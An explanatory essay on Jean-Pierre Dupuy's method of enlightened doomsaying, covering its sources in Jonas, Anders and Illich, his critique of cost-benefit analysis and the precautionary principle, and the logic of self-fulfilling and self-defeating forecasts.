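# Enlightened Doomsaying: Jean-Pierre Dupuy's Method for Acting on Predicted Catastrophe

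## What enlightened doomsaying claims and where it comes from

Enlightened doomsaying (in French, *catastrophisme éclairé*, also translated as "enlightened catastrophism") is a method for facing large catastrophes before they happen. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy proposed it in a 2002 book and has reworked it several times since. He is mainly concerned with nuclear war and climate change, but he also worries about financial collapse and runaway technologies such as synthetic biology. The method covers what someone who foresees a disaster should say in a public warning, and how the people who hear it should picture the future if they are to act in time.

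Such a warning can discredit the person who gives it, whether or not people act on it. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst in the spring. If the town repairs the dam, spring passes quietly and the engineer looks like an alarmist. If the town does nothing and the dam bursts, the forecast was right but the warning was useless. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy adds that the prophet gets no thanks in the second case either, and that people may even accuse him of causing the disaster. On the first case, he quotes the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979; English translation 1984) that prophets of doom speak to prevent what they predict. Jonas thought it would be unjust to deride them afterwards, since "To have been wrong may have been their merit." The word "may" matters because the town would also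 see a quiet spring if the dam had been sound all along, so nobody can tell from the outcome alone whether the warning prevented a disaster or led to needless repairs.

Dupuy proposes that people treat a predicted catastrophe as part of a future as fixed as the past. They should imagine themselves after the event, looking back at the present. He expects this view to move them to prevent the catastrophe. He holds that it is necessary, meaning that it cannot fail to happen, but not certain, a term that describes what someone knows or believes. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy (2020) complains that some French writers on collapse credit him with the idea, which he calls absurd, that people best avoid a catastrophe by being certain it will happen.

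The proposal looks contradictory, as Dupuy acknowledges. If the disaster is part of a fixed future, no one can prevent it, so preventing it would show that it was never part of that future. His proposed solution depends on an unusual theory of time, which he calls projected time, and on giving the catastrophe a very small weight in the future even when people respond well. He accepts this much metaphysics because he thinks plain warnings fail, since people often know that a disaster is coming and still do not believe it.

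### The basic terms

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that, once announced, leads people to act in ways that make it come true. The usual example is a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors who believe it rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A self-defeating prophecy leads people to act in ways that prevent it from coming true. For example, a radio station forecasts heavy traffic on the coast road at noon, and so many drivers leave at nine instead that the road is clear at noon.

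An announcement can partly fulfil and partly defeat a prediction. Dupuy (2013), in *Crisis and the Sacred*, observes that an economic crisis starts when someone foresees and announces it, not on the date foreseen. If an economist with a large following says in March that markets will crash in June, the announcement may cause the crash in March, making the prediction right about the crash but wrong about its date.

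Bison Futé, the French road-traffic service, tells drivers what the roads would be like if nobody changed plans, so nothing puzzling follows when drivers do change them. Dupuy does not count this as prophecy. A prophet, in his sense, announces the one future that will happen. A prophet of doom whose warning prevents the disaster has therefore announced something false, and if he expected to prevent it, he knew the announcement was false when he made it. To solve this problem, Dupuy looks for a way to warn of disaster that has the structure of a self-fulfilling prophecy, so that the announced future still holds after the audience has reacted, even though the warning is meant to prevent something.

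Dupuy offers his method as a rival to two established ways of deciding about danger. One is cost-benefit analysis, which means choosing the option with the best balance of gains and losses, each weighted by its probability. A cyclist who owns an €800 bicycle and puts the chance of theft this year at 5 per cent faces an expected loss of €40. An insurance policy costs €60, so on this analysis the cyclist should not buy it.

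The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against grave or irreversible harm. A town follows this rule if it closes a well when early tests suggest the water contains a dangerous chemical, before toxicologists agree on what dose makes people ill. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy quotes a legal version, which he attributes to the Maastricht treaty, that requires the measures to be "effective and proportionate" and to come "at an economically acceptable cost". He thinks that in practice the principle is usually cost-benefit analysis under a grander name.

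### Dupuy and his books

Dupuy, born in 1941, trained as an engineer at the École polytechnique and the École des Mines in Paris and entered the Corps des Mines, an elite corps of French state engineers. He then taught social and political philosophy at the École polytechnique, where he founded CREA, a research centre for philosophy and cognitive science, in 1982. For decades he has also taught one quarter a year at Stanford. On his Stanford University profile page, *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, he writes that much of his work since 2001 has been on catastrophe and the problem of evil, and that it has led him to a third position beyond fatalism and complacency. Fatalists and complacent people disagree about what is coming, but neither group sees any point in acting.

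Dupuy published *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* in 2002, and the English translation, *How to Think About Catastrophe*, appeared in 2022. In *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a review of the translation, Childs says Dupuy wrote the book in the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks. Dupuy criticizes current thinking about risk in the first two of the book's three parts and presents his own solution in the third.

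Dupuy describes two later books as further stages of his thinking. *L'Avenir de l'économie* (2012), translated as *Economy and the Future* (2014), is about markets and describes how a society can coordinate itself by agreeing on an image of the future and treating it as a fixed point of reference. He applied the method to nuclear weapons in a 2019 book, published in English in 2023 as *The War That Must Not Occur*. There he states most bluntly what the method demands, which is that once a major catastrophe appears possible, people must assume it will occur.

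*The Mark of the Sacred* (2013), first published in French in 2008, differs somewhat from these works. It draws on the ideas of René Girard, a French theorist of religion who held that rituals and prohibitions use violence to hold violence back. Dupuy likes to say that the sacred "contains" violence in both senses of the verb, because it has violence inside it and keeps violence in check. In 2020 he applied the same pun to his own method, writing that a good prophecy of doom should announce a happy future that contains the disaster in both senses.

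### Jonas, Jonah and the duty to foresee

Jonas gave Dupuy the moral starting point. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he argued that an ethics made for dealings between neighbours was no longer adequate, because modern technology let people put humanity's existence at risk. He concluded that when good and bad forecasts of a technology's long-term effects conflict, and nobody can say which is right, people should give the bad one more weight. His reason was that a person may gamble with what is his own but has no right to gamble with the existence of humankind.

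Dupuy sees a problem with this ethics for the future. The larger a technology's possible consequences, the stronger the duty to foresee them. But the technologies with the largest consequences set off complex processes, which nobody can foresee. Most philosophers accept that no one has a duty to do the impossible ("ought implies can"), so the duty seems to lapse in the very cases Jonas designed it for.

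Dupuy follows Jonas in thinking that only a change in metaphysics can get ethics out of the trap, and he blames the ordinary belief that the future is not real. On a common view, a sentence about a future free action, such as "John will pay back his debt tomorrow", is neither true nor false today. If so, Dupuy reasons, the future contains nothing for people to know or fear. He considers it a plain logical error to infer from free will that the future is unreal. Even if he is right, his remedy of treating the future as real may give people a reason to care about what it holds, but it does not improve their forecasts.

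Dupuy also departs from the usual way of talking about duties to future generations. John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is the standard modern treatment, based justice on a contract between parties who can do things for each other. Later generations can do nothing for earlier ones, and Rawls admitted that his principles did not carry over. Dupuy also doubts that people will ever care personally about anonymous beings who do not yet exist, so he bases the duty on what the living stand to lose. He argues that if they leave humanity no future, they destroy the meaning of all human history, including their own lives.

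Dupuy calls the difficulty of the successful warning the Jonah paradox. Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* quotes a passage in which he explains that the name refers to both Hans Jonas and the biblical prophet, who is also called Jonas in French. Dupuy put Hans Jonas's remark about alarmists under the same heading in a 2009 Stanford class, and Chou (2009) published the slides in *The Problem of Evil in Literature, Film, and Philosophy*.

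The story fits the problem closely. In *The Prophecy of Jonas*, as the Douay-Rheims Bible titles the book, God orders Jonah to preach against the wicked city of Nineveh. Jonah runs away to sea, spends three days inside a great fish, and finally goes. He announces, without conditions, that Nineveh has forty days left. The people believe him, fast and put on sackcloth, and God spares them. Jonah is furious. He tells God that he fled because he knew God was merciful and would relent, which means he had foreseen that his prophecy would turn out false if it led the people to repent.

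Jonah's case is easier than a modern forecaster's in two ways. The reader has God's word that the threat was serious and that the repentance averted it, an assurance no one can give the engineer with the dam. The people of Nineveh also believed the warning at once.

### Anders's Noah

For an audience that does not believe, Dupuy turns to Günther Anders (1902–1992), who studied at Marburg with Jonas and with Hannah Arendt, whom he later married. Anders disliked systematic treatises and often wrote in parables. Dupuy often returns to one that retells the biblical flood.

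Noah is tired of predicting a catastrophe that never comes and that no one takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which custom allows only for someone mourning a child or a wife, and walks into the city. A curious crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah answers that many have died, and that they are the dead. They laugh and ask when this happened. "Tomorrow," he says. He explains that the day after tomorrow, the flood will be something that has been, and no one will be left to remember or mourn, so he is mourning them today. Then he goes home, washes off the ashes and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false." A roofer comes later with the same offer.

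Noah speaks to the crowd about the flood in the future perfect, as something that will have happened, though he has no new evidence about the weather. Dupuy takes the core of his method from this. He also adopts the response of the carpenter, who accepts the flood as a fact and starts working to make it untrue.

The parable is less tidy than Dupuy's use of it suggests. It is already raining over the mountains when the roofer arrives, and an ark cannot stop a flood, so the two men can only hope to falsify Noah's statement that everyone will be dead. That is a smaller success than Nineveh's, which was never destroyed. The parable also cannot show how real crowds would respond to a man in mourning dress.

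Dupuy (2005), in *The Ethics of Technology before the Apocalypse*, adopts Anders's explanation of why ordinary warnings leave people unmoved. Anders contrasted the German verbs *herstellen* (to make) and *vorstellen* (to picture to oneself), arguing that people can now make things whose effects they cannot picture. In Dupuy's nuclear example, citizens told that their country is preparing to kill twenty million children if the worst comes to the worst "remain as cold as ice". Holding a funeral for people who are still alive is an attempt to make the event small enough to feel.

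Anders also thought the danger would never pass. Even if states scrapped every nuclear weapon, they would still know how to build new ones, so humanity lives on what he called a reprieve. On that view, the prophet has to keep warning people even after a warning succeeds.

### Illich and institutions that defeat their purpose

Ivan Illich (1926–2002), a Vienna-born priest and critic of industrial society, influenced Dupuy in the 1970s. Illich's central idea was counterproductivity. In *Apocalypse Now!*, Brother John (2022) describes it as a general law that institutions people develop for good ends tend to grow until they defeat those ends.

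In *The religious underpinnings of Ivan Illich's thought*, Dupuy explains that people can meet most of their needs in two ways. They can do things for themselves, such as walking, learning out of curiosity and staying healthy by living sensibly, or they can rely on services such as motor transport, schools and hospitals. Up to a point, the services strengthen what people can do for themselves. Past a certain threshold, the services reshape the surroundings so much that people can no longer manage alone. People then need more of the service, and its spread makes them more dependent still.

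Dupuy's example is the car, and he worked out the figures with his research team. They added the hours that the French spent driving and looking after their cars to the hours they worked to pay for them, and got a total of more than four hours a day. Dividing the distance travelled by that time gave an average speed of a little over four miles an hour, which is slower than a bicycle. The result depends on treating an hour at work as equal to an hour on the road. Dupuy grants that one may contest this. Someone who enjoys their job, for example, would not treat the two as equal.

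Illich's idea bears on doomsaying because it describes how a disaster can happen without anyone wanting it. Childs reports that Dupuy links it to a conjecture by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster that the more rigid the relations between individuals are, the more the whole seems to its members to have its own momentum, which they cannot control. This momentum feels like fate to them, although they are producing it themselves. When Dupuy asks people to regard the catastrophe as destiny, he is building on an experience he thinks industrial societies already have.

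Dupuy also took from Illich's critique the notion of the detour, the capacity to step back in order to leap further, as when people save money in order to invest it. The danger, as he describes it, is that people forget the detour is only a detour and mistake the means for the end. In 2020 he wrote that the prophet who announces a fixed future takes a "metaphysical detour" to get people moving in the right direction. His method is therefore open to the failure that Illich found in schools and hospitals. People are supposed to accept the catastrophe as fixed in order to escape it, and they become fatalists if they keep the belief but forget its purpose.

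## Why Dupuy rejects cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle

French law has contained the precautionary principle since 1995, when parliament passed an environmental statute known as the Barnier law. Dupuy quotes the definition and names the statute in *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (2003). In his later English talk, he mistakenly attributes the same words to the Maastricht treaty.

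Lawyers distinguish precaution from prevention. Descamps (2024) explains in *Brève histoire du principe de précaution* that prevention deals with a risk that science has established, while precaution deals with one whose probability nobody can assess. A council practises prevention when it puts a guard rail on a bend where cars keep leaving the road, and precaution when it restricts a new pesticide because early studies suggest it may harm bees.

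Dupuy thinks the legal definition of the precautionary principle undermines itself. It calls for "proportionate" measures at an acceptable cost, but nobody can say what is in proportion to damage of unknown size. He treats this as an easy point and considers three other objections fundamental. He argues that the principle is based on a mistaken view of the kind of uncertainty people face, that it doesn't account for how moral judgment works, and that it wrongly assumes inaction comes from ignorance when the real obstacle is disbelief. In *Penser les événements extrêmes*, Dupuy (2010) regards the principle as a sophisticated way of weighing costs against benefits, so all three objections also apply to cost-benefit analysis.

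### Uncertainty that research cannot remove

In 2000 the biologist Philippe Kourilsky and the lawyer Geneviève Viney wrote a report on precaution for the French prime minister. They assigned prevention to "known" risks and precaution to "potential" ones. Dupuy recognises this as the older distinction between risk and uncertainty, which the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew separately in 1921. A risk has a probability that people can measure, as an insurer does from its records of house fires, while an uncertainty has no measurable probability. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, quotes Keynes on matters with "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

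The American statistician Leonard Savage removed the boundary between risk and uncertainty in 1954. He proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a probability for every event. These probabilities are subjective, meaning they describe how the person would bet. Suppose a farmer would be equally happy with a ticket that pays €100 if it rains on Saturday or one that pays €100 if he draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them red. His probability of rain is then 30 per cent, whatever the weather records show.

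On Savage's theory, not knowing a probability makes no difference to a choice. An engineer may think a dam's chance of failing this year is either 1 per cent or 9 per cent, and find the two figures equally credible. She averages them and gets 5 per cent. Under the theory, she should then make the same choice as a colleague whose long records show a failure rate of 5 per cent. Dupuy concludes that economists who accept Savage's theory cannot see any essential difference between precaution and prevention, and that this is why precaution in practice turns into cost-benefit analysis.

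His history is oversimplified, because the distinction came back within a few years. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion unknown to the player. The player names a colour, draws a ball and wins $100 if the colour matches. Many people don't mind which colour they name, but whichever they choose, they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix.

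No subjective probabilities fit these choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think that red has less than an even chance in the other urn, and preferring the known urn when betting on black implies the same about black. But the two chances must add up to one. Ellsberg reported that many thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices after seeing the inconsistency.

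A strict Bayesian, who treats every probability as a degree of belief and updates it on evidence, can argue that Ellsberg's players are making a mistake. Other theorists have built formal models of the players' caution. In *On the Precautionary Principle*, the French economist Olivier Godard (2026) highlights a 2002 paper in which Henry and Henry express the difference between risk and ambiguity within decision theory. They also show that a decision-maker who rejected every ambiguous action would do worse than necessary. Economists therefore have the tools to distinguish precaution from prevention.

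Dupuy goes beyond Knight's distinction by arguing that the uncertainty about new threats is objective. He compares it to the roll of a die. A being with unlimited powers of calculation could predict how the die will fall, but people never will, however much research they do, so for them the uncertainty is a permanent fact about their situation. He thinks people are in the same position with future catastrophes, and he gives three reasons.

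Dupuy's first reason is that ecosystems have tipping points. A shallow lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for decades and then suddenly turn murky. Dupuy says cost-benefit analysis is useless while the threshold is far off, because there seems to be no cost to count. Near the threshold it is meaningless, because all that matters is not crossing it.

An analyst who suspects a threshold can still estimate an expected cost. Suppose one of the next ten tonnes of fertiliser will tip the lake, and each is equally likely to do it. If a murky lake would cost the town €5 million, the next tonne has an expected cost of €500,000, even though the water is still clear. But "equally likely" is a guess. Dupuy adds in his 2003 paper that nobody knows where the thresholds are. Ecologists can study where a lake's threshold lies, though, so this looks like ordinary missing knowledge. His objection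 is stronger when the possible loss is enormous, because the recommendation then depends almost entirely on the guessed probability. If the loss is human extinction, an analyst who puts the chance at one in a thousand and another who puts it at one in a million will recommend very different policies, and neither may have evidence against the other.

Dupuy's second reason concerns technical systems, where positive feedback can amplify small early accidents until they set the direction of the whole system. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) expect nanotechnology to make this worse. They think its engineers will give up control on purpose, by trying to build things that organise themselves and counting it as a success when those things surprise them.

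Feedback of this kind makes a system's path unpredictable, but it does not always rule out probabilities. Mathematicians illustrate this with Pólya's urn, which starts with one black ball and one white ball. The player repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. An early run of black makes later black balls more likely, and the share of black eventually settles near a value that nobody could have predicted at the start. The probabilities are still known, because every final share between zero and one is equally likely. With real technologies, nobody knows the equivalent rules, so nobody can calculate the probabilities this way.

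Dupuy's third ground is logical. Nobody can predict today what people will first discover in ten years, because predicting the discovery would mean making it now. This rules out detailed forecasts of future knowledge, but not vaguer ones. An engineer can reasonably expect batteries to get cheaper without knowing which invention will lower the price. Dupuy himself again uses the example of the market crash that happens sooner because it was forecast. That example depends on how people react to a forecast, so it doesn't stop an analyst from making a forecast she keeps to herself.

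All three grounds concern prediction, and a Bayesian can accept them and still assign probabilities. Dupuy answers that each coming catastrophe is a singular event, with no series of similar cases from which to take a frequency. But Bayesians can assign probabilities without such a series. Bookmakers, for example, offer odds on elections that will happen only once, and they lose money if their odds are poor. Such a probability may still be worthless. Sunstein cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who asks whether anyone would act on a political scientist's probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. There is no sharp line between the two examples, and Dupuy does not show that nuclear war or climate change is closer to the Norwegian case than to the election.

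Dupuy also objects that authorities cannot always tell whether the conditions for applying the principle hold. The law applies where certainty is lacking, so they have to know that they do not know. Sometimes they are unaware of their own ignorance, which Dupuy compares to the blind spot in the eye, where people see nothing without noticing. But his own method has the same gap, because nobody can announce a catastrophe that no one has thought of. Anders's Noah could mourn tomorrow's dead because he had a flood in mind.

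Finally, Dupuy doubts that research reliably reduces uncertainty, because scientists sometimes discover complications that nobody had suspected. Godard and Lagadec (2003) report in *Crises et précaution* that one economic model of precaution, by Gollier, Jullien and Treich, treats all scientific uncertainty as something that progress will reduce, which is the assumption Dupuy attacks. But Dupuy goes too far when he calls growing uncertainty "inconceivable" for anyone who equates uncertainty with missing knowledge. A walker who is 99 per cent sure that a mushroom is edible may drop to 60 per cent when she finds conflicting information in a field guide. She has learned something and become less sure, and the standard rules of probability can easily describe the change.

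### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists have rules for choosing even when nobody can give a probability. In the dam example, with invented figures, leaving the dam alone costs the town nothing if the spring is quiet and €100 million if there is a flood. Reinforcing it costs €10 million if the spring is quiet and €30 million, including repairs, if there is a flood.

Three decision rules let the town choose without a probability of flood. Under the maximin rule, the town compares the worst cases and chooses the least bad, so it reinforces the dam. Under minimax regret, it compares each result with the best it could have had in the same circumstances, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smaller. It could end up €70 million worse off than it needed to be if it leaves the dam alone, but only €10 million worse off if it reinforces, so it reinforces again. The economist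 Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving the worst case a weight α and the best case the remaining 1 − α. Leaving the dam alone then scores −100α, and reinforcing it scores −10(1 − α) − 30α, or −10 − 20α, so the town reinforces whenever α is greater than one eighth.

Precautions have costs of their own. A town that strictly followed maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would pay €99 million for certain to avoid a possible loss of €100 million. Sunstein finds the rule tempting under Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities are unknown, but he also sees serious problems with it. He thinks such uncertainty is real and may affect the regulation of artificial intelligence. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he treats maximin as most important for extremely bad outcomes to which science cannot assign probabilities, such as the worst cases of global warming. As a general policy,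 he prefers a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the gravest risks, together with close attention to costs and benefits.

Regulators have not settled the matter either. In the United States, a White House office reviews the cost-benefit analysis behind every significant regulation. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) identifies a blind spot in this system for disasters whose probability nobody can quantify, and reports that decision science has no agreed solution. *Incorporating Catastrophic Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis* proposes that agencies borrow a format from environmental impact statements to set out the crucial uncertain outcomes. Dupuy is therefore right that cost-benefit analysts have trouble with such disasters, but specialists are working on the problem without changing their view of time.

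Dupuy has another objection to cost-benefit analysis, which these rules do not address. Dupuy (2004) argues in *Les rêves de la raison* that a risk requires a possible harm that people agree is bad, some degree of likelihood, and a population whose losses serve as the measure. Some effects of technology lack all three. The US National Science Foundation predicted that nanotechnology would bring about a change of civilisation. Dupuy asks who could say whether such a change would be good or bad, let alone assign it a probability. He harshly criticises a French ministry brochure for asking readers to trust that the benefits would far outweigh the drawbacks when nobody had weighed them.

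Dupuy has found a real limit of cost-benefit analysis. Analysts measure gains and losses by what people want, so they have no fixed scale for judging a technology that changes those wants. But this does not help the case for doomsaying, because we cannot announce a change of civilisation as a catastrophe if we cannot say whether it would be good or bad.

### Precaution in proportion

The precautionary principle also has critics who think it demands too much. *Au-delà du principe de précaution* (2010) counts twenty or more incompatible definitions, ranging from versions that no reasonable person would oppose to very demanding ones. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) attacks the demanding kind, which requires anyone who creates a potential risk to prove that their activity is safe. He objects that such a rule "leads in no direction at all", because doing nothing also creates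 risks. For example, a health agency that blocks a new vaccine for fear of side effects leaves people exposed to the disease.

The French definition is milder, and Godard defends it in the part of *Crises et précaution* that he wrote alone. He lists many possible measures short of a ban, including monitoring, research, public information and taxes. Godard says authorities should choose among them based on how grave the damage could be, what level of safety they aim for, what each measure costs and how plausible the scientific case for the danger is. A mere conjecture might justify monitoring, while a ban needs strong evidence. He admits that the first three considerations are in the spirit of cost-benefit analysis and that economists did not need a new principle to state them. This concedes a good part of Dupuy's charge. Godard considers the new elements to be the grading of plausibility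 and the duty to act before the evidence is complete.

Godard also limits the principle's scope to dangers that lie between complete ignorance and established risk, and he says outright that it can do nothing about ignorance. This partly weakens the blind-spot objection. Elsewhere he argues that proportionate precaution passes the test of being applied to itself, since it still leads to balanced decisions over the longer term.

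Godard mainly criticizes Jonas, who held that people must do nothing that might endanger humanity's survival. To follow this rule, people have to tell potentially apocalyptic actions from harmless ones. But Jonas also held that science will never foresee all the distant effects of technology. If so, people cannot be certain that any action is harmless, and they must treat every action as potentially apocalyptic. The rule then forbids all actions and cannot help people choose among them.

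Godard (2006), in *Le principe de précaution n'est pas un catastrophisme*, extends the charge of inconsistency to other forms of catastrophism, including Dupuy's. He also describes an unintentional kind. A panel that considers only the possible harms of a new chemical will find it most alarming at the start, because nobody has yet refuted any of the frightening hypotheses, so the panel will want more drastic measures the less it knows.

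Dupuy had already tried to block this criticism in his 2003 paper. He reasons as if a possible catastrophe will necessarily happen, but he means this to restrict what people may count as possible, not to turn every small fear into a certainty. This is a fair but incomplete answer, because someone still has to decide which catastrophes count as possible. It is hard to see how they could do so without grading the evidence, much as Godard recommends.

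Sainteny (2021), in *Le principe de précaution mérite-t-il tant de défiance ?*, defends the precautionary principle by looking at how it has been used in France. He finds that French lawmakers and courts have seldom applied the principle and that people often invoke it for decisions it doesn't cover. If he is right, French experience is weak evidence about what the principle can do, for critics and supporters alike.

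### Judging a gamble by how it turns out

Dupuy's second fundamental objection begins with an urn that holds two black balls for every white one. A player guessing the colour of each draw should always say black, although he will be wrong about a third of the time. When a white ball comes out, he loses, but he was still right to say black. In probability theory, later information cannot change whether a decision was rational.

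Dupuy argues that moral judgment, by contrast, depends partly on the outcome. A man knowingly drinks too much at a party and drives home in the rain. He brakes late at a red light and slides over the pedestrian crossing. If the crossing is empty, he only gets a fright, but if a child is there, he kills the child, and the law and other people judge him far more harshly for the same driving. Dupuy thinks the outcome matters even for a sober driver who has done nothing wrong.

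Dupuy borrows the British philosopher Bernard Williams's best-known example of "moral luck". A painter whom Williams calls Gauguin leaves his wife and children for Tahiti, hoping to produce great art. In Williams's view, only success could justify this choice, and Gauguin cannot know when he leaves whether he has the talent to succeed. Dupuy puts humanity in Gauguin's place. By developing its technical powers, humanity has made a choice that may end well or in disaster, and only later generations will be able to judge it.

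Many people will reject the premise. Kant held that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing, and on that view the drunk driver who hits nobody is just as blameworthy as the one who kills, only luckier. The case of the sober driver also supports Dupuy's argument less than he needs. Williams discussed a similar case, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own, and noticed that onlookers try to console the driver. They would hardly do that if they blamed him. His regret is deep and particular to him, but it does not show that he chose badly.

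Even people who accept moral luck need advice before they know the outcome, and Dupuy recognizes this. He says that people cannot foresee how their actions will be judged, but they can foresee that the judgment will depend on what happens, and they should make sure that their descendants never have to say "too late". This advice is sensible, but people can follow it without leaving decision theory, because it is close to minimax regret, a rule that Savage himself proposed in 1951.

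Moral luck can also excuse recklessness. If success can justify Gauguin after the fact, it can justify a civilisation that ran appalling risks and happened to survive. The demand for caution therefore needs another basis, which for Dupuy is Jonas's rule against gambling with the existence of humankind.

### Knowing without believing

Dupuy's main objection to the precautionary principle is that it assumes the wrong reason for people's failure to act. Under the principle, governments should not let scientific uncertainty delay them, which suggests that uncertainty is what usually holds them back. He says that before anyone spoke of precaution, governments did not practise prevention either, but waited for the disaster to happen. In his view, people fail to act because they cannot believe that the worst will come, even when they know that it will.

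Dupuy's main example is the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who learned on 4 August 1914 that Germany had declared war on France. Bergson recalled that until then war had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". He could see from the evidence that it was likely, but he could not take seriously that it would happen. When it did, he was struck by how simply such an enormous event had become real. Dupuy sees the same pattern after September 11. People who had found the attacks unthinkable soon came to see them as part of the normal order of things, and within a month American officials were reminding the public how grave they had been.

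Dupuy takes the explanation from Bergson, who wrote that an artist "creates the possible at the same time as the real". On this view, *Hamlet* was not possible until Shakespeare wrote it, and only then could people say that it had been possible all along. Dupuy extends this to destruction and concludes that a catastrophe becomes possible only by happening. People have to believe that a disaster is possible before they will prevent it, but if they succeed, it never happens and so never becomes possible, which makes their efforts look pointless.

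Bergson's own essay, *The Possible and the Real*, suggests a solution. He accepted that *Hamlet* was possible before it was written, in the sense that no insurmountable obstacle stood in its way, and denied only that it already existed as an idea. To prevent a war or a flood, people only need to know that it is possible in the first sense. A French minister in July 1914 could know that nothing ruled out war without picturing it in detail. Bergson's experience may therefore reflect a weakness of imagination, of the kind Anders described, which more vivid warnings might remedy. Experiments could test whether such warnings work.

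Dupuy also relies on the English environmental writer David Fleming, who proposed an "inverse principle of risk evaluation". Under this principle, a community recognises a risk to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. Dupuy applies this to progress, arguing that questioning it would disrupt so much that people prefer not to believe in the danger.

If Fleming is right, however, people who deny a danger because they see no way out need to see one, and a prophet who insists that the disaster is fixed may give them another reason to look away. In Anders's parable the carpenter comes to build an ark, and Fleming would probably have thought that the ark mattered as much as the mourning clothes. Fleming's principle is also a generalisation from examples, and Dupuy offers no test of it.

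Inaction also has simpler explanations, some of which Dupuy gives himself. In his 2003 paper he complains that politicians look no more than five years ahead and no further than their own borders. He adds that experts warn governments in private because they are afraid of causing panic. A minister may fully believe that a dam will burst in twenty years and still spend the money on something voters will notice before the next election. Her incentives are the problem, and a protected maintenance budget or an independent safety agency might solve it without changing her beliefs about the future. Dupuy replies that politics will not change until people change their ethics, but he does not show that the ethical change has to come first.

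The philosopher Catherine Larrère and the agronomist and sociologist Raphaël Larrère argue in an interview with André (2020) that people can avoid catastrophes, in the plural, if they make ecology political again and stop telling a single story about the whole planet. *Le pire n'est pas certain*, the French Ministry of Agriculture's reading note on their book of the same title, summarises their objection that theorists of collapse predict a single outcome for the Earth while describing it as a system too complex to predict.

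Dupuy has distanced himself from the collapse writers' certainty, but his own argument has a similar tension. He attacks precaution for misjudging uncertainty, saying that nobody can foresee how complex systems will behave, yet he also argues that the real obstacle is disbelief and that there is little or no uncertainty, which is at most an alibi. He could reply that people know roughly where their way of life is heading without knowing when or how it will fail. That would remove the contradiction, but it would also leave a large role for research and precaution.

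His predictions support this. In 2003 Dupuy wrote that the era of cheap fossil fuels was ending because companies were no longer finding new reserves and had reached the technical limits of extraction. He said that none of this was uncertain and that the experts knew it. Over the next two decades, American companies learned to extract oil from shale on a large scale, and the country's crude output more than doubled. Climate change, which he considered the gravest of his reasons, remained a threat. But governments that had planned for the oil shortage he described would have made a mistake out of ignorance, however firmly they believed it was coming.

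## When a warning changes the outcome it predicts

An engineer who fears for a dam can make a flat prediction that it will burst in April. She can instead give a conditional warning that it will burst in April if the town makes no repairs. Or she can work out how the town will probably react to her warning and announce the remaining risk, say a 10 per cent chance of a burst. Suppose the town heeds her and repairs the dam, and it holds. The flat prediction is then false because people heeded it. The conditional warning may still be true, since it was about a town that made no repairs, and the risk estimate may still be right, since a dam with a 10 per cent chance of bursting would usually hold.

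Bison Futé's traffic forecasts are conditional warnings, which avoid any paradox but don't quite tell drivers what they need to know. Someone choosing between leaving at nine and leaving at noon wants to know how busy the road will be once other drivers have heard the forecast too. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a navigation system after a concert. The system shows a small country road as the fastest way home, so many drivers take it and it jams. To help these drivers, a forecaster has to allow for their reactions, but each figure she might announce produces a different reaction, so it is not obvious that any figure will turn out right.

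### Whether a public forecast can be right

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it described and so make itself wrong (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). He thought forecasts of natural events did not have this problem. The American sociologist Merton (1948) made the same contrast in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. Astronomers who predict the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit, but a rumour that a bank is insolvent can ruin the bank.

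Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, a condition that people often drop. The bank in his parable is flourishing until its depositors hear the rumour. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the bank's collapse as proof that he was right, and Merton wrote that this "perpetuates a reign of error". He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, found that it had still attracted little attention sixty years later.

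Biggs adds that the people involved must misunderstand what has happened. Depositors do not realise that their own withdrawals broke the bank. British drivers keep left because they expect others to do so, but they know this, so Biggs does not count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Dupuy describes his method both with and without this misunderstanding. He says that a lone prophet succeeds best when his listeners do not know that he has allowed for their reactions, which is close to Biggs's condition. He also describes a group that knowingly adopts a shared picture of its future, which is more like driving on the left.

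Three scholars answered Morgenstern in 1954. They found that a public prediction can change events and still come true, provided that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, meaning that it never jumps. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices and distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't affect events. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the one who is behind.

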